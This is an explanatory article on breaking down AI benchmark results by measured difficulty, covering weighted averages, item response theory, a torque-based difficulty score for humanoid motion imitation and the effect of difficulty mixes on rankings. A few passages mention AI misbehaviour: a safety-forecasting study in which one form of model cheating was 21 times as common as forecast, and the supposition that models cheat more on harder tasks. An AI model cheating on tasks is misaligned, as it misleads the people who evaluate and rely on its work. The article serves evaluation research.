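# Breaking down AI evaluation results by measured difficulty

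## What one score leaves out and what a difficulty variable adds

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's attempts at them. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix or movements for a robot to copy. Evaluators run a model on all of them and usually publish one number, the average score, which is called the aggregate score. Researchers use it to rank models and to track a single model's progress during training.

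Evaluators can instead record how hard each task is and report results by difficulty. The number or level they record is a difficulty variable (statisticians would call it a covariate). Tasks within one range of this variable form a stratum, which evaluators can score separately. One robotics benchmark, for example, scores humanoid controllers separately on motions with low and high torque sensitivity.

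Evaluations already produce most of the data needed for such breakdowns. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, points out that every benchmark run produces a result for each item, and that evaluators routinely discard these results once they have the average. Several faults, such as questions that no longer separate one model from another, are visible only in the item-level results.

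### The score as a weighted average

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Model A succeeds on 95% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, while model B succeeds on 85% and 60%. A completes 76 easy tasks and 4 hard ones, and B completes 68 and 12, so both score 80%.

The tie comes from the mix of tasks. An aggregate score is a weighted average of the success rates in the strata, and the weights are the shares of easy and hard tasks:

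aggregate score = (share of easy tasks × success rate on easy tasks) + (share of hard tasks × success rate on hard tasks)

With half the tasks easy and half hard, the same two models would score 57.5% and 72.5%. Whoever chooses the tasks also decides how much easy and hard tasks count toward the score, often without meaning to. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) formally treat a benchmark as a distribution of questions over difficulty and prove theorems on how far that distribution can distort a comparison.

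Published results show the effect in a milder form. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinExam-10K*, gave 17 models 10,198 multiple-choice questions in the style of two professional finance examinations. They then sorted the questions into bands by how well the models had done on them. Three of the 17 are enough to make the point (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
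| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.92 | 82.13 | 34.68 | 85.29 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96.73 | 69.72 | 19.82 | 80.09 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 95.05 | 71.54 | 23.02 | 79.82 |

The model with the best overall score, 85.29%, gets about a third of the hard questions right. Easy questions dominate the total because they make up 6,578 of the 10,198 questions. GPT-5.6-Luna scores slightly higher than Claude-Sonnet-5 overall but lower on both the medium and the hard questions. If the three difficulty bands were weighted equally, Claude-Sonnet-5 would lead by 63.2% to 62.1%. These gaps are too small to justify choosing one model over the other, but the ranking does depend on how many questions of each difficulty the test includes.

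The same arithmetic applies to misbehaviour rates. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Its overall rate is 4.8% on a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are easy, and 16.2% on one where only 20% are easy. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report rates for the same model that differ by more than a factor of three.

Safety testers meet this problem regularly, because they tend to pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for OpenAI to forecast whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. One used prompts from real use that had already led earlier models to misbehave. The other took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among kinds of misbehaviour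 that both methods covered and whose true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample gave the right direction 92% of the time and the selected prompts 54%. Forecasts from the uniform sample could still be far off, and one form of cheating turned out to be 21 times as common as forecast. The study shows that results from prompts chosen to cause trouble carry over poorly to ordinary use, but it cannot show how misbehaviour varies with difficulty, because nobody graded the prompts for it.

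### Where the difficulty numbers come from

A breakdown is only as good as its difficulty variable, and evaluators have three places to get one: the task, people, or AI models.

Task-based difficulty comes from the task itself, as when a toy shop grades jigsaw puzzles by the number of pieces. It takes little effort to compute and anyone can recompute it, but it can measure the wrong thing. A 500-piece puzzle of plain blue sky can take longer than a 1,000-piece puzzle of a street market. Evaluators therefore have to test whether a given property matters. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) did so in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, using 45,769 programming tasks in which an AI agent had to repair a fault in existing code. They used properties fixed before the agent began to predict whether it would succeed in at least one of its attempts. Given one solved and one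 unsolved task at random, their best predictor ranked the solved one as easier about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest signals were the number of lines that the reference solution deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. Predictions based only on the wording of the request ranked the pair correctly 60% of the time, little better than guessing.

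That is good evidence that structure matters, but it has two limitations. All the attempts came from one agent, and an agent that searches through files differently might find different tasks hard. The reference solution is also an imperfect measure of the work required, since a one-line repair may take a long chain of reasoning to find. Al-Haque and Johnson still recommend reporting results by difficulty quartile, which would show whether an agent improved on tasks that were already easy or on hard ones.

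Benchmark makers who base difficulty on human judgment or performance use expert ratings, school grades or the time an expert needs. These measures help readers judge what kind of work a model can take over. But they are noisy, because experts differ in skill and raters disagree for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well the AI marks matched theirs. The human disagreement reflected ambiguous questions and vague marking guides.

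Models and people may also find different things hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They compared these estimates with the usual measures of difficulty, including school grade. The correlations were positive but weak on a set of school science questions, and most were absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test.

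Human difficulty ratings seem to track model performance better in competition mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and the average accuracy of models, where −1 would be perfect agreement. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-based difficulty generally rose with the five human-set levels of the MATH-500 benchmark, with a few exceptions, such as the lowest level in geometry. Human ratings therefore help predict how hard models will find questions in some subjects but help very little in others, so evaluators have to check whether the ratings are useful in the subject they are testing.

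Model-based difficulty comes from how well AI models did on a task or how long they worked on it. A crumpled receipt is hard in this sense if most receipt-scanning apps misread it. The simplest version, which *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses, is the share of a chosen group of models that fail the question, so the difficulties can change when the group does. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that AI systems form a small, constantly changing population, so difficulties based on them may shift too often to be useful.

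The deeper problem is circularity. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) describes how human testers measure a question's difficulty by giving it to people of known ability, but know that ability only from earlier tests. With AI models, the circularity can be more direct. If a model belongs to the group used to define "hard", its own failures help label questions as hard, so its low score on hard questions partly results from the definition. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the difficulty bands for each model without that model's answers. Kordi and colleagues checked their difficulty estimates on a family of models outside the original group, and accuracy still fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

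Leaving a model out does not solve every problem, because models also fail defective questions, and a count of failures cannot distinguish those from demanding ones. Of the 1,437 questions in the hard band of FinExam-10K, 1,065 lacked a table, exhibit or passage needed to answer them. On the 372 complete questions, the best score rose from 34.68% to 54.57%. These questions were still hard, as only three of the 17 models beat the 30.40% expected from random guessing. But the original figure would have been badly misleading as a measure of financial reasoning.

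### The success curve

With many tasks and a fine-grained difficulty variable, an evaluator can go beyond two or three strata and draw a success curve, which shows a model's probability of success at each level of difficulty. The curve normally slopes downwards, and the aggregate score is its average height over the tasks that happen to be in the benchmark.

Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, gives the curve a definite shape. From a table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly, it estimates the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. As Sun and colleagues explain, this improves on counting failures because it takes account of who failed: a question that defeats only weak models is easier than one that defeats strong ones. The simplest version, also known as the Rasch model, is

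P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a model has ability 2 and a question has difficulty 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the model's chance of success is 1/1.37, or about 73%.

In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question, and the curves of two models can never cross. But A does better on easy tasks and B on hard ones, so their observed curves do cross. Since each got 80 of the same 100 tasks right, the Rasch model would give them the same ability and reproduce the tie. IRT is a good way to place tasks on a scale, but to learn where a particular model fails, an evaluator still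 has to plot its observed results along that scale and see where they depart from the fitted curve.

### Ability and safety-relevant behaviour

The discussion of success so far has been about ability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is what the model tends to do. For example, a model may know how to explain building a biological weapon but decline to do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction and provides grading scales for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. Safety-relevant behaviour is conduct that can do harm whether or not the model completes the task, such as cheating, obeying a harmful request or planning a dangerous action.

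Models succeed less often on harder tasks, more or less by definition, but their behaviour has no such predictable relation to difficulty. A model might cheat more often on harder tasks because it can't solve them honestly, or cause harm less often because it can't carry out the harmful plan. If a model refuses requests by topic, its refusal rate may not change with difficulty at all.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give another reason to keep ability and propensity apart. More ability never hurts, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model that picks the $500 gamble and a timid one that picks the certain $10 both miss the best option. They also object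 to single propensity scores, because these depend on the mix of situations in the test and reflect ability as well as propensity when those situations vary in difficulty. For their own experiments, they wrote easy questions so that a wrong choice would reflect propensity and not a lack of ability.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that confusion can be. The study tested eight AI agents that operate a phone at 684 risky moments, such as a screen asking for payment, and recorded whether each agent took the safe action, took the unsafe action or did nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.6%, but Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%. In the other cases where AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action, it did nothing useful, and that harmlessness could disappear as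 the agent became more capable.

Comparisons between models also suggest that safety does not simply follow ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were better at telling safe records from unsafe ones overall (a rank correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising the safe ones (0.16). Both studies compare different models on a fixed set of tasks, so they do not establish how one model's conduct changes as its tasks get harder.

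To find out whether behaviour fails at particular difficulty levels, evaluators need to record behaviour on each task, along with a difficulty variable that does not depend on that behaviour. They can then check whether cheating or compliance with harmful requests is concentrated at one level, increases steadily with difficulty, or is about equally common at every level.

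## Humanoid motions sorted by the torque they demand

In robotics, evaluators can compute a measure of a task's difficulty from its physics, without running any of the systems under test. The Torque Variation Score, for example, grades recorded human movements by how hard they should be for a simulated humanoid to learn. Meng, Chen and colleagues wanted to tell whether a humanoid copies a movement badly because its controller is weak or because the movement is hard to learn. They introduced the score as the Motion Difficulty Score in *Benchmarking Humanoid Imitation Learning with Motion Difficulty* (2025), and renamed it in the version accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Distinguishing Imitation Error from Intrinsic Motion Learning Difficulty*.

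### Copying a movement

In motion imitation, a simulated body reproduces a recording of a person moving, called the reference. Meng and colleagues took their references from AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture data. A program called the controller moves the body by applying turning forces, or torques, at its joints. Developers train the controller by reinforcement learning. It tries different torques, receives a higher reward the closer the body stays to the reference, and gradually shifts towards the torques that earned more.

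The usual measure of failure is the mean per-joint position error, which is the distance between each joint and its position in the reference motion, averaged over all joints and all moments of the clip. Averaging again over all clips gives an aggregate score, where lower is better. A single trained controller's error can range from about 16 mm for standing still with the arms out (a "T-pose") to over 150 mm for movements such as a long jump.

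Meng and colleagues tested two controllers, UHC and PHC+. UHC successfully copies 97% of the motions in AMASS, but it uses an artificial outside force to steady the body when it loses balance. PHC+ is an improved version of UHC's successor, PHC, and uses no such force, so a comparison of the two controllers also reflects this difference.

### Why torque affects learning

The score is based on the argument that a controller learns less by trial and error when a movement needs more torque for the same change in position. Suppose shifting a hand by 1 cm takes 1 extra unit of torque in one movement and 50 in another. If the controller tries changes of 5 units, the hand shifts by 5 cm in the first movement and 1 mm in the second. Since the reward depends on position, the 5 cm shift changes it noticeably, and the controller learns whether the change helped. The 1 mm shift barely changes the reward,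 so the controller learns very little.

Meng and colleagues describe the second situation as a flat reward landscape. They contrast an easy movement, a hand wave, with a hard one, standing on one leg, where the reward is high in a very narrow region and level almost everywhere else. They define a movement's difficulty as how much the required torques change when the pose changes slightly.

To test for the flat reward landscape, they disturbed the pose by three increasing amounts while running the trained PHC+ controller and recorded the reward. On movements scoring below 150, the reward fell 15%, from 263.99 to 224.75. On movements scoring above 350, it fell 1.5%, from 190.63 to 187.74, and hardly changed between the smallest disturbance and the largest.

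The plateau could be a result of poor imitation as well as a cause of it. PHC+ started with a lower reward on the hard movements, which suggests that it was already copying them less well, and a body already far from the reference has less reward to lose. The experiment also disturbed the pose of a trained controller, whereas the argument is about changes in torque during learning. A more direct test would vary the torques early in training and measure how much the reward changes.

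The argument also treats each instant separately, so it leaves out part of what makes balancing difficult. When a humanoid stands on one leg, a wrong torque may barely move the body at first but topple it a second later.

### Three components and a weighted sum

The calculation starts from the standard equation for a body made of rigid parts:

M(q) · a + h(q, v) = τ + f

Here q is the pose and position of the body, v its velocity and a its acceleration. M describes how the body's mass resists acceleration, h covers gravity and the effects of rotation, f stands for outside forces such as the floor pushing on the feet, and τ is the set of torques. For a known movement, the equation gives the torques required. Differentiating the equation shows how much each torque would change if the pose, velocity or acceleration changed slightly. These sensitivities form a table called the Jacobian, from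 which Meng and colleagues derive three components.

Spectral diversity measures the total amount of torque variation. Imagine all the small deviations from the recorded movement as a ball. The equation turns this ball into a stretched shape in the space of torques, and the Jacobian's singular values, written σ, are the factors by which it stretches in each direction. Adding up their logarithms gives the logarithm of the shape's volume, apart from a constant:

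spectral diversity = Σ log σ

A larger volume means that small deviations call for a wider range of torques, which makes the movement harder.

To compute variance diversity, Meng and colleagues take the variance of each joint's sensitivities across time and directions of rotation, then add up the logarithms of these variances. They write that a smaller variance means a harder movement, but their formula gives this component a positive weight, so a larger variance raises the score. They also write that the variance corresponds to the size of the singular values, which fits the positive weight. Dropping the component makes the score a worse predictor of error, so the formula is probably right and the claim about smaller variance wrong.

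Segment diversity reflects how difficulty is spread over a clip. Meng and colleagues cut each clip into four parts, compute spectral diversity for each and take the average. For a given total, the result is highest when all four parts are equally demanding. They reason that a movement with some easy parts is easier to learn. In a kick, for example, a controller can first learn to shift its weight and lift the leg, which gives it a stable start for the fast extension and the recovery of balance.

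The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.4 × spectral diversity + 0.3 × variance diversity + 0.3 × segment diversity

Meng and colleagues computed it for more than 30,000 clips. All the clips have 100 frames, so their spectral diversity, which is summed over the whole clip, can be compared. Each clip takes one to two minutes on a desktop processor, so the whole collection would take roughly 500 to 1,000 hours on one machine.

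They chose the weights empirically. If they picked the weights that best matched UHC's errors, the score is partly circular, as model-based difficulty is, but their check suggests this matters little. With a weight of 0.7 on any one component, the rank correlation between the score and UHC's error was between 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the chosen weights. The small differences also suggest that the three components, all derived from the same Jacobian, largely measure the same thing.

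### How well the score predicts error

Meng and colleagues compared the score with the error on over 3,000 clips. The rank correlation was 0.66 for UHC and 0.82 for PHC+, where 1 means that sorting the clips by score and by error gives the same order. These are strong correlations for a score computed without running either controller. Dropping any one component of the score lowered the correlation to between 0.58 and 0.62 for UHC and between about 0.78 and 0.80 for PHC+.

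The score orders clips much better than it predicts the size of the error. The Pearson correlations between score and error, which measure how closely the two follow a straight line, were 0.48 for UHC and 0.65 for PHC+. A straight line therefore accounts for about 23% of the variation in UHC's error and 42% in PHC+'s. Some hard clips produce sudden, very large errors, and clips with nearly the same score can have quite different errors.

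Three of the published examples have scores in the reverse order of UHC's errors. An ordinary walk scores 337, a kick 329 and a fast jump 316, while UHC's errors on them are 48, 56 and 131 mm. Most people would also call the walk the easiest of the three.

The clips came from the movements the controllers had trained on. That is appropriate for measuring how hard movements are to learn, but it doesn't show how well the score predicts errors on new movements.

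### Results by stratum

Meng and colleagues then reported the error below three thresholds of the score (mean error in mm):

| Controller | Score below 200 | Score below 300 | Score below 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UHC | 27.79 | 45.75 | 62.94 |
| PHC+ | 30.38 | 39.01 | 59.50 |

PHC+ has the lower error overall, and researchers generally regard it as the better controller. On the easiest movements, however, UHC's error is 2.59 mm lower, which an aggregate score would not show. UHC's artificial steadying force might explain this advantage, but Meng and colleagues did not test that.

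The strata overlap, because each column includes all the clips in the columns to its left. UHC beats PHC+ on clips below 200 but trails it on all clips below 300, so PHC+ must be ahead on the clips between 200 and 300. The size of that lead depends on how many clips each stratum contains, which Meng and colleagues do not report. It would be about 10 mm if a quarter of the clips below 300 also score below 200, and about 16 mm if half do.

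It is unclear which controller is better on clips that score between 300 and 350. PHC+ leads by 6.74 mm on all clips below 300 but by only 3.44 mm on all clips below 350. Assuming that both controllers ran on the same clips, the lead between 300 and 350 depends on what share of the clips below 350 also score below 300. If that share is 40%, PHC+ leads by about 1.2 mm in this range, but if it is 60%, UHC leads by about 1.5 mm. UHC could therefore be better on both the easiest movements and some of the hardest.

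Six clips that appear among the published examples for both controllers make this possibility harder to dismiss (error in mm):

| Clip | Score | UHC | PHC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw | 259.71 | 25.28 | 56.15 |
| Kick | 328.67 | 55.56 | 73.65 |
| Walk | 337.27 | 48.20 | 65.85 |
| Fast run | 349.02 | 150.21 | 103.23 |
| Spin | 355.95 | 62.57 | 70.10 |
| Hop | 358.54 | 63.40 | 73.85 |

UHC has the lower error on five of the six, including four that score above 300. PHC+ has the lower error only on the fast run, but by 47 mm. Six examples chosen as illustrations can't disprove PHC+'s better average over thousands of clips. They do suggest that its average may be better because it avoids a few very large errors, which the median error in each stratum would help test.

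The table has no error bars either, so the 2.59 mm reversal could reflect a steady difference across many easy clips or a few unusual ones. It also leaves out everything above 350, such as the spin and the hop, although a reader would most expect a controller to fail on the hardest movements.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the order of training matters. They took 1,000 movements from each of three separate bands, easy (below 200), medium (200 to 300) and hard (above 300), and trained two versions of a PHC controller for 9,000 episodes each. One version trained on all the movements from the start. The other trained on the easy ones for 3,000 episodes, on the easy and medium ones for the next 3,000, and on all of them for the last 3,000. Starting with the easy movements cut the overall error from 48.08 to 45.22 mm. Most of the gain was on the easy movements, where the error fell from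 36.30 to 31.08 mm. It fell only from 49.94 to 49.52 mm on the medium movements and from 60.79 to 59.18 mm on the hard ones.

The breakdown changes what the overall gain means. If training drew evenly on the available movements, the second version trained on easy movements for about 5,500 episodes instead of 3,000, so extra practice may explain much of its improvement there. It trained on hard movements for only about 1,000 episodes, a third as many as the first version, and still did slightly better on them. The result on hard movements is more interesting, but a difference of 1.6 mm in a single comparison could easily be chance.

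### A single point of failure

Meng and colleagues also looked for the difficulty at which each controller starts to fail. For every possible threshold, they subtracted the mean error of the clips below it from the mean error of the clips above it. They called the threshold with the largest difference the "maximum imitable difficulty". It was 308 for UHC and 320 for PHC+, which they took as evidence that PHC+ can handle harder movements before it starts to fail.

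The method always returns a threshold, whether or not there is a breakdown, so the name overstates what the method can show. If clips are spread evenly over the scale and the error rises in a straight line, the difference between the two means is the same at every threshold, and chance alone determines which threshold gives the largest measured difference. A sharp break would produce a clear peak, but to recognise one, a reader would need to see the difference at every threshold, along with a measure of uncertainty.

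The published examples do not fit a sharp limit either. The ordinary walk scores 337, above the "maximum" of both controllers, yet UHC copies it with an error of 48 mm and PHC+ with 66 mm. UHC makes a large error on the fast jump, although the jump scores lower than the walk, at 316, just above UHC's threshold.

To support the measure, Meng and colleagues computed it for a PHC controller every 1,500 steps from step 1,500 to step 12,000 of its training. The threshold rose steadily as the controller improved, so it tracks progress in training, but the ordinary average error usually does too. The gap between 308 and 320 is weak evidence that the two controllers fail at different levels of difficulty.

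### Corrupted recordings

A movement can also get a high score because the recording is wrong. Meng and colleagues took a natural jump with a score of 319 and randomized the rotations of four joints in the left leg. The score rose above 500, and corrupting more joints raised it above 600. They also picked visibly unnatural sequences from a set of recordings made with body-worn sensors, and those with contorted limbs scored above 360.

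They present this as a way to find faulty recordings, and it may work well for gross faults. Milder faults are harder to separate from difficult movements, since a genuine fast spin scores 372. A hard stratum may therefore contain some movements that no person made, much as the hard band of FinExam-10K contained many defective questions. Evaluators should check the highest-scoring clips before attributing failures on them to the controller.

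### Bands of motion and visibility in other benchmarks

Computer vision researchers reported results by properties of the task well before the Torque Variation Score. In 2012, Butler, Wulff and colleagues, in *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation*, tested programs that estimate how far each pixel moves from one video frame to the next. They reported the error separately for pixels moving less than 10, 10 to 40 and more than 40 pixels per frame. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *mpi sintel flow*, a summary of the project, the error in the fastest band was about 45 times that in the slowest. The programs' ranking also varied with speed. On the most realistic version of the film, the program with the lowest error on slow pixels came fifth of six overall, while a classic method from 1981 was worst on slow pixels and second best on fast ones.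 Fast pixels also disappear from view more often, so Butler and colleagues also reported the error on pixels visible in only one of the two frames.

The KITTI driving benchmark, described in *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, sorts the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street photographs by how well they can be seen. "Easy" objects are at least 40 pixels tall, fully visible and at most 15% cut off by the edge of the image. "Moderate" objects may be as small as 25 pixels, partly hidden and up to 30% cut off, while "Hard" ones may be difficult to see and up to 50% cut off. An object that meets the Easy limits also meets the other two, so the levels overlap, as the torque strata do. KITTI ranks detectors by their Moderate results. In its table for cars, the fifth-placed detector scores 95.08% on Hard, higher than the leader's 93.21%. The organisers note that people failed to recognise about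 2% of the Hard objects, so a perfect score at that level is not possible.

Newer humanoid benchmarks mostly group movements by kind. *HumanTracker* (2026) sorts about 153 hours of recordings into four families by the failures they expose, and reports results for each family alongside the aggregate because the families differ in size. *DynaMimic* (2026) breaks down one set of results by contact and intensity. It cuts the recordings into segments of up to ten seconds and restarts the humanoid at the beginning of each, so that a fall during a short, difficult passage does not count as a failure on an easier one that follows.

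MotionBench, which Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, used to compare four controllers, has more than 1,000 movements that evaluators can split by type and duration. Its main measure of progress is the share of each movement that the controller completes before it fails outright or drifts too far off course. The averages were as follows (in per cent):

| Controller | Upper body | Locomotion | In place | Dynamic | Low posture | All |
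|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoloMotion 1.3.2 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 82.5 | 93.1 |
| HoloMotion 1.4.0 | 95.2 | 71.0 | 83.1 | 54.3 | 68.0 | 77.9 |
| SONIC release | 93.8 | 63.4 | 74.7 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 72.7 |
| SONIC low-latency | 93.8 | 52.5 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 67.4 |

All four do well on upper-body movements and differ mainly on walking, dynamic and low-posture ones. HoloMotion 1.4.0 does far worse than version 1.3.2, particularly on dynamic movements, so its developers know where to look. However, "dynamic" and "low posture" describe different demands rather than steps on a scale, so readers can't tell from the table how quickly performance declines as a movement gets harder.

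The strongest claim for the Torque Variation Score is Meng and colleagues' conclusion that a large error on a low-scoring movement points to a weak controller, while a large error on a high-scoring one reflects a fundamental limit on learning. The inference about low-scoring movements is reasonable if the recording is sound. But a correlation measured on two controllers does not establish a fundamental limit, since a better controller might succeed where both fail. On the dynamic movements in MotionBench, three controllers completed between 48% and 56% on average. An evaluator who had seen only those three might have blamed the movements, but HoloMotion 1.3.2 completed 90.4%. Li and colleagues did not compute torque scores, so this does not test the claim directly, though it does show the risk of inferring a limit from the failures of a few controllers.

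There is even less evidence from physical robots. Meng and colleagues transferred a few movements to the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and saw its controller do worse as the score rose, until both legs barely moved in the hardest dance. They did not measure the errors. Li and colleagues measured errors on a real G1, using the two SONIC controllers and 25 clips. The average position error was 11% higher than in simulation for one controller and 19% higher for the other. They used only clips that a controller had completed without failure in every simulated attempt. This was a sensible precaution with an expensive machine, but it excluded the movements on which the controllers were most likely to fail.

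## How the mix of easy and hard questions shapes an average

The comparison between the humanoid controllers UHC and PHC+ depended on how many movements of each difficulty went into the average. Sun and colleagues worked out in general how far the mix of difficulties can mislead, then measured that mix in 25 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and tasks for AI agents.

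Every question can be placed on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). In a benchmark of n questions, each one has a weight of 1/n in the average, so a range of difficulty counts in proportion to the number of questions in it. The average can mislead if the questions cluster at difficulties that matter little to the user, or if they leave part of the scale empty, so that an improvement there does not affect the score.

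### Estimating the difficulties

Sun and colleagues based the difficulties on models' results. For the 21 benchmarks that do not involve agents, they ran 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. To get a wide range of ability, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers and drew one model at random from each, then added one from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted every question 32 times in four small sets of competition mathematics, 8 times in the other mathematics benchmarks and 4 times in the rest. For the four agent benchmarks, they used published results for 15 to 66 models, with one attempt per task.

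They fitted the Rasch model to these results, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They then rescaled each benchmark so that its easiest question sits at 0 and its hardest at 1. A difficulty of 0.5 on one benchmark therefore can't be compared with 0.5 on another.

The difficulty estimates hardly depend on any single model. When Sun and colleagues dropped each of the 12 models in turn, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. The order of difficulty could still differ for a quite different group of models, such as the strongest current ones. Sun and colleagues also tried a more flexible version of IRT that lets some questions separate strong from weak models more sharply than others. The simpler version was the better choice for 21 benchmarks. On the other four, the flexible version fitted better but gave numerically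 unstable estimates.

### How far a comparison can be distorted

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how far model B is ahead of model A on some intended mix of difficulties, but has only a benchmark with a different mix. Sun and colleagues prove that

|lead on the benchmark − lead on the intended mix| ≤ L × W

W is the distance between the two mixes, measured as the smallest average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. L is the fastest rate at which B's lead changes with difficulty. Moving a question by a distance d changes B's lead on it by at most L × d. Averaging over all the questions shows that B's average lead differs between the two mixes by at most L × W.

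In a small example, B trails A by 16 percentage points on the easiest questions and leads by 24 on the hardest, and its lead rises in a straight line between them. L is then 40 points over the whole scale. The benchmark has five fairly easy questions, while the intended mix is evenly spread:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, benchmark | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
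| B's lead (points) | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| Difficulty, intended mix | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B's lead (points) | −12 | −4 | +4 | +12 | +20 | +4 |

The questions have to move by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so W is 0.2 and L × W is 8 points. B is 4 points behind on the benchmark but 4 points ahead on the intended mix, and this 8-point difference is the largest the theorem allows. If B's lead on the intended mix had been more than 8 points, the benchmark could not have reversed the order.

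An evaluator who knows what the model is for can choose the intended mix accordingly. A help desk that handles mostly routine questions, for example, should test mostly on routine questions. For evaluators who know nothing about where two models differ, Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest choice. Let ρ be B's average lead over the whole scale, and let V be the smallest lead that a given mix could show, wherever on the scale B's strength happens to lie. Then

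V ≤ ρ, with equality only for an even spread

Suppose B leads by 20 points on one half of the difficulty scale and ties on the other, so ρ is 10 points. If 80% of a benchmark's questions are in the easier half, B's average lead is 16 points when it leads on the easier half and 4 points when it leads on the harder half. If the questions are spread evenly, the average lead is 10 points in both cases.

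However, whether a spread is even depends on the difficulty scale. If evaluators instead measured difficulty by the share of models that fail each question, the spacing between questions would change, and an even spread could become uneven. The theorem doesn't determine which scale to use.

On the IRT scale, 10 of the 25 benchmarks are 0.10 or more away from an even spread. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, is the furthest at 0.178, and MATH-500 is next at 0.164. If B's lead changed as fast as in the example, the mix of questions in MATH-500 could distort that lead by up to 6.6 points. But Sun and colleagues do not report L for any real pair of models, so these distances do not show that any published ranking is wrong.

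Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so. They took eight mathematics benchmarks and removed questions from the crowded parts of each until the rest were more evenly spread. They checked whether each benchmark ranked the models more like the other seven did. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The correlation did not change for three of the eight. The mix can therefore considerably affect how a particular benchmark ranks models, but most of these benchmarks already ranked the models much as the others did.

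### Gaps in the scale

Developers also use benchmarks to check whether a model is improving during training. Let G be the widest stretch of the scale with no questions in it, and suppose that a model has improved by some amount throughout a stretch of width w. The evaluator picks a test with a false-alarm rate of α, say 5%. Sun and colleagues prove the following about the chance of detection that such a test can guarantee:

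- if w ≤ G, it is α, however many times the evaluator repeats the benchmark
- if w > G, it approaches 100% as the number of repetitions grows

The limit exists because the whole improvement may fall inside the gap. The model's chance of success on every actual question would then be unchanged, and repeating the questions would only measure those chances more precisely. With a guarantee of 5%, the evaluator could then do no better than ignoring the results and announcing an improvement at random 5% of the time.

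This is a worst case because the improvement has to stop abruptly at the edges of the gap. The bound on distortion assumes that differences between models change gradually with difficulty. A model that gets much better at questions of difficulty 0.5 will probably also improve somewhat at 0.4 and 0.6, and its scores on questions there would reflect that.

Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap of at least 0.10. The most prominent are AIME24 and AIME25, which developers often use to monitor training. Each has 30 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The largest gap is 0.179 in AIME24 and 0.158 in AIME25, and in each set the five largest gaps together cover about half the scale.

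Any set of 30 questions has large gaps in difficulty. If the easiest and hardest questions sat at the two ends of the scale and the other 28 fell at random, the largest gap would average about 0.14, and the five largest would cover about 46% of the scale. The AIME sets are therefore only a little patchier than random placement would make them, and their main problem is that they are small. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a clearer case of uneven coverage. Its largest gap is 0.165, compared with about 0.035 for random placement.

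To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues developed a method called BenchFill, which works as follows:

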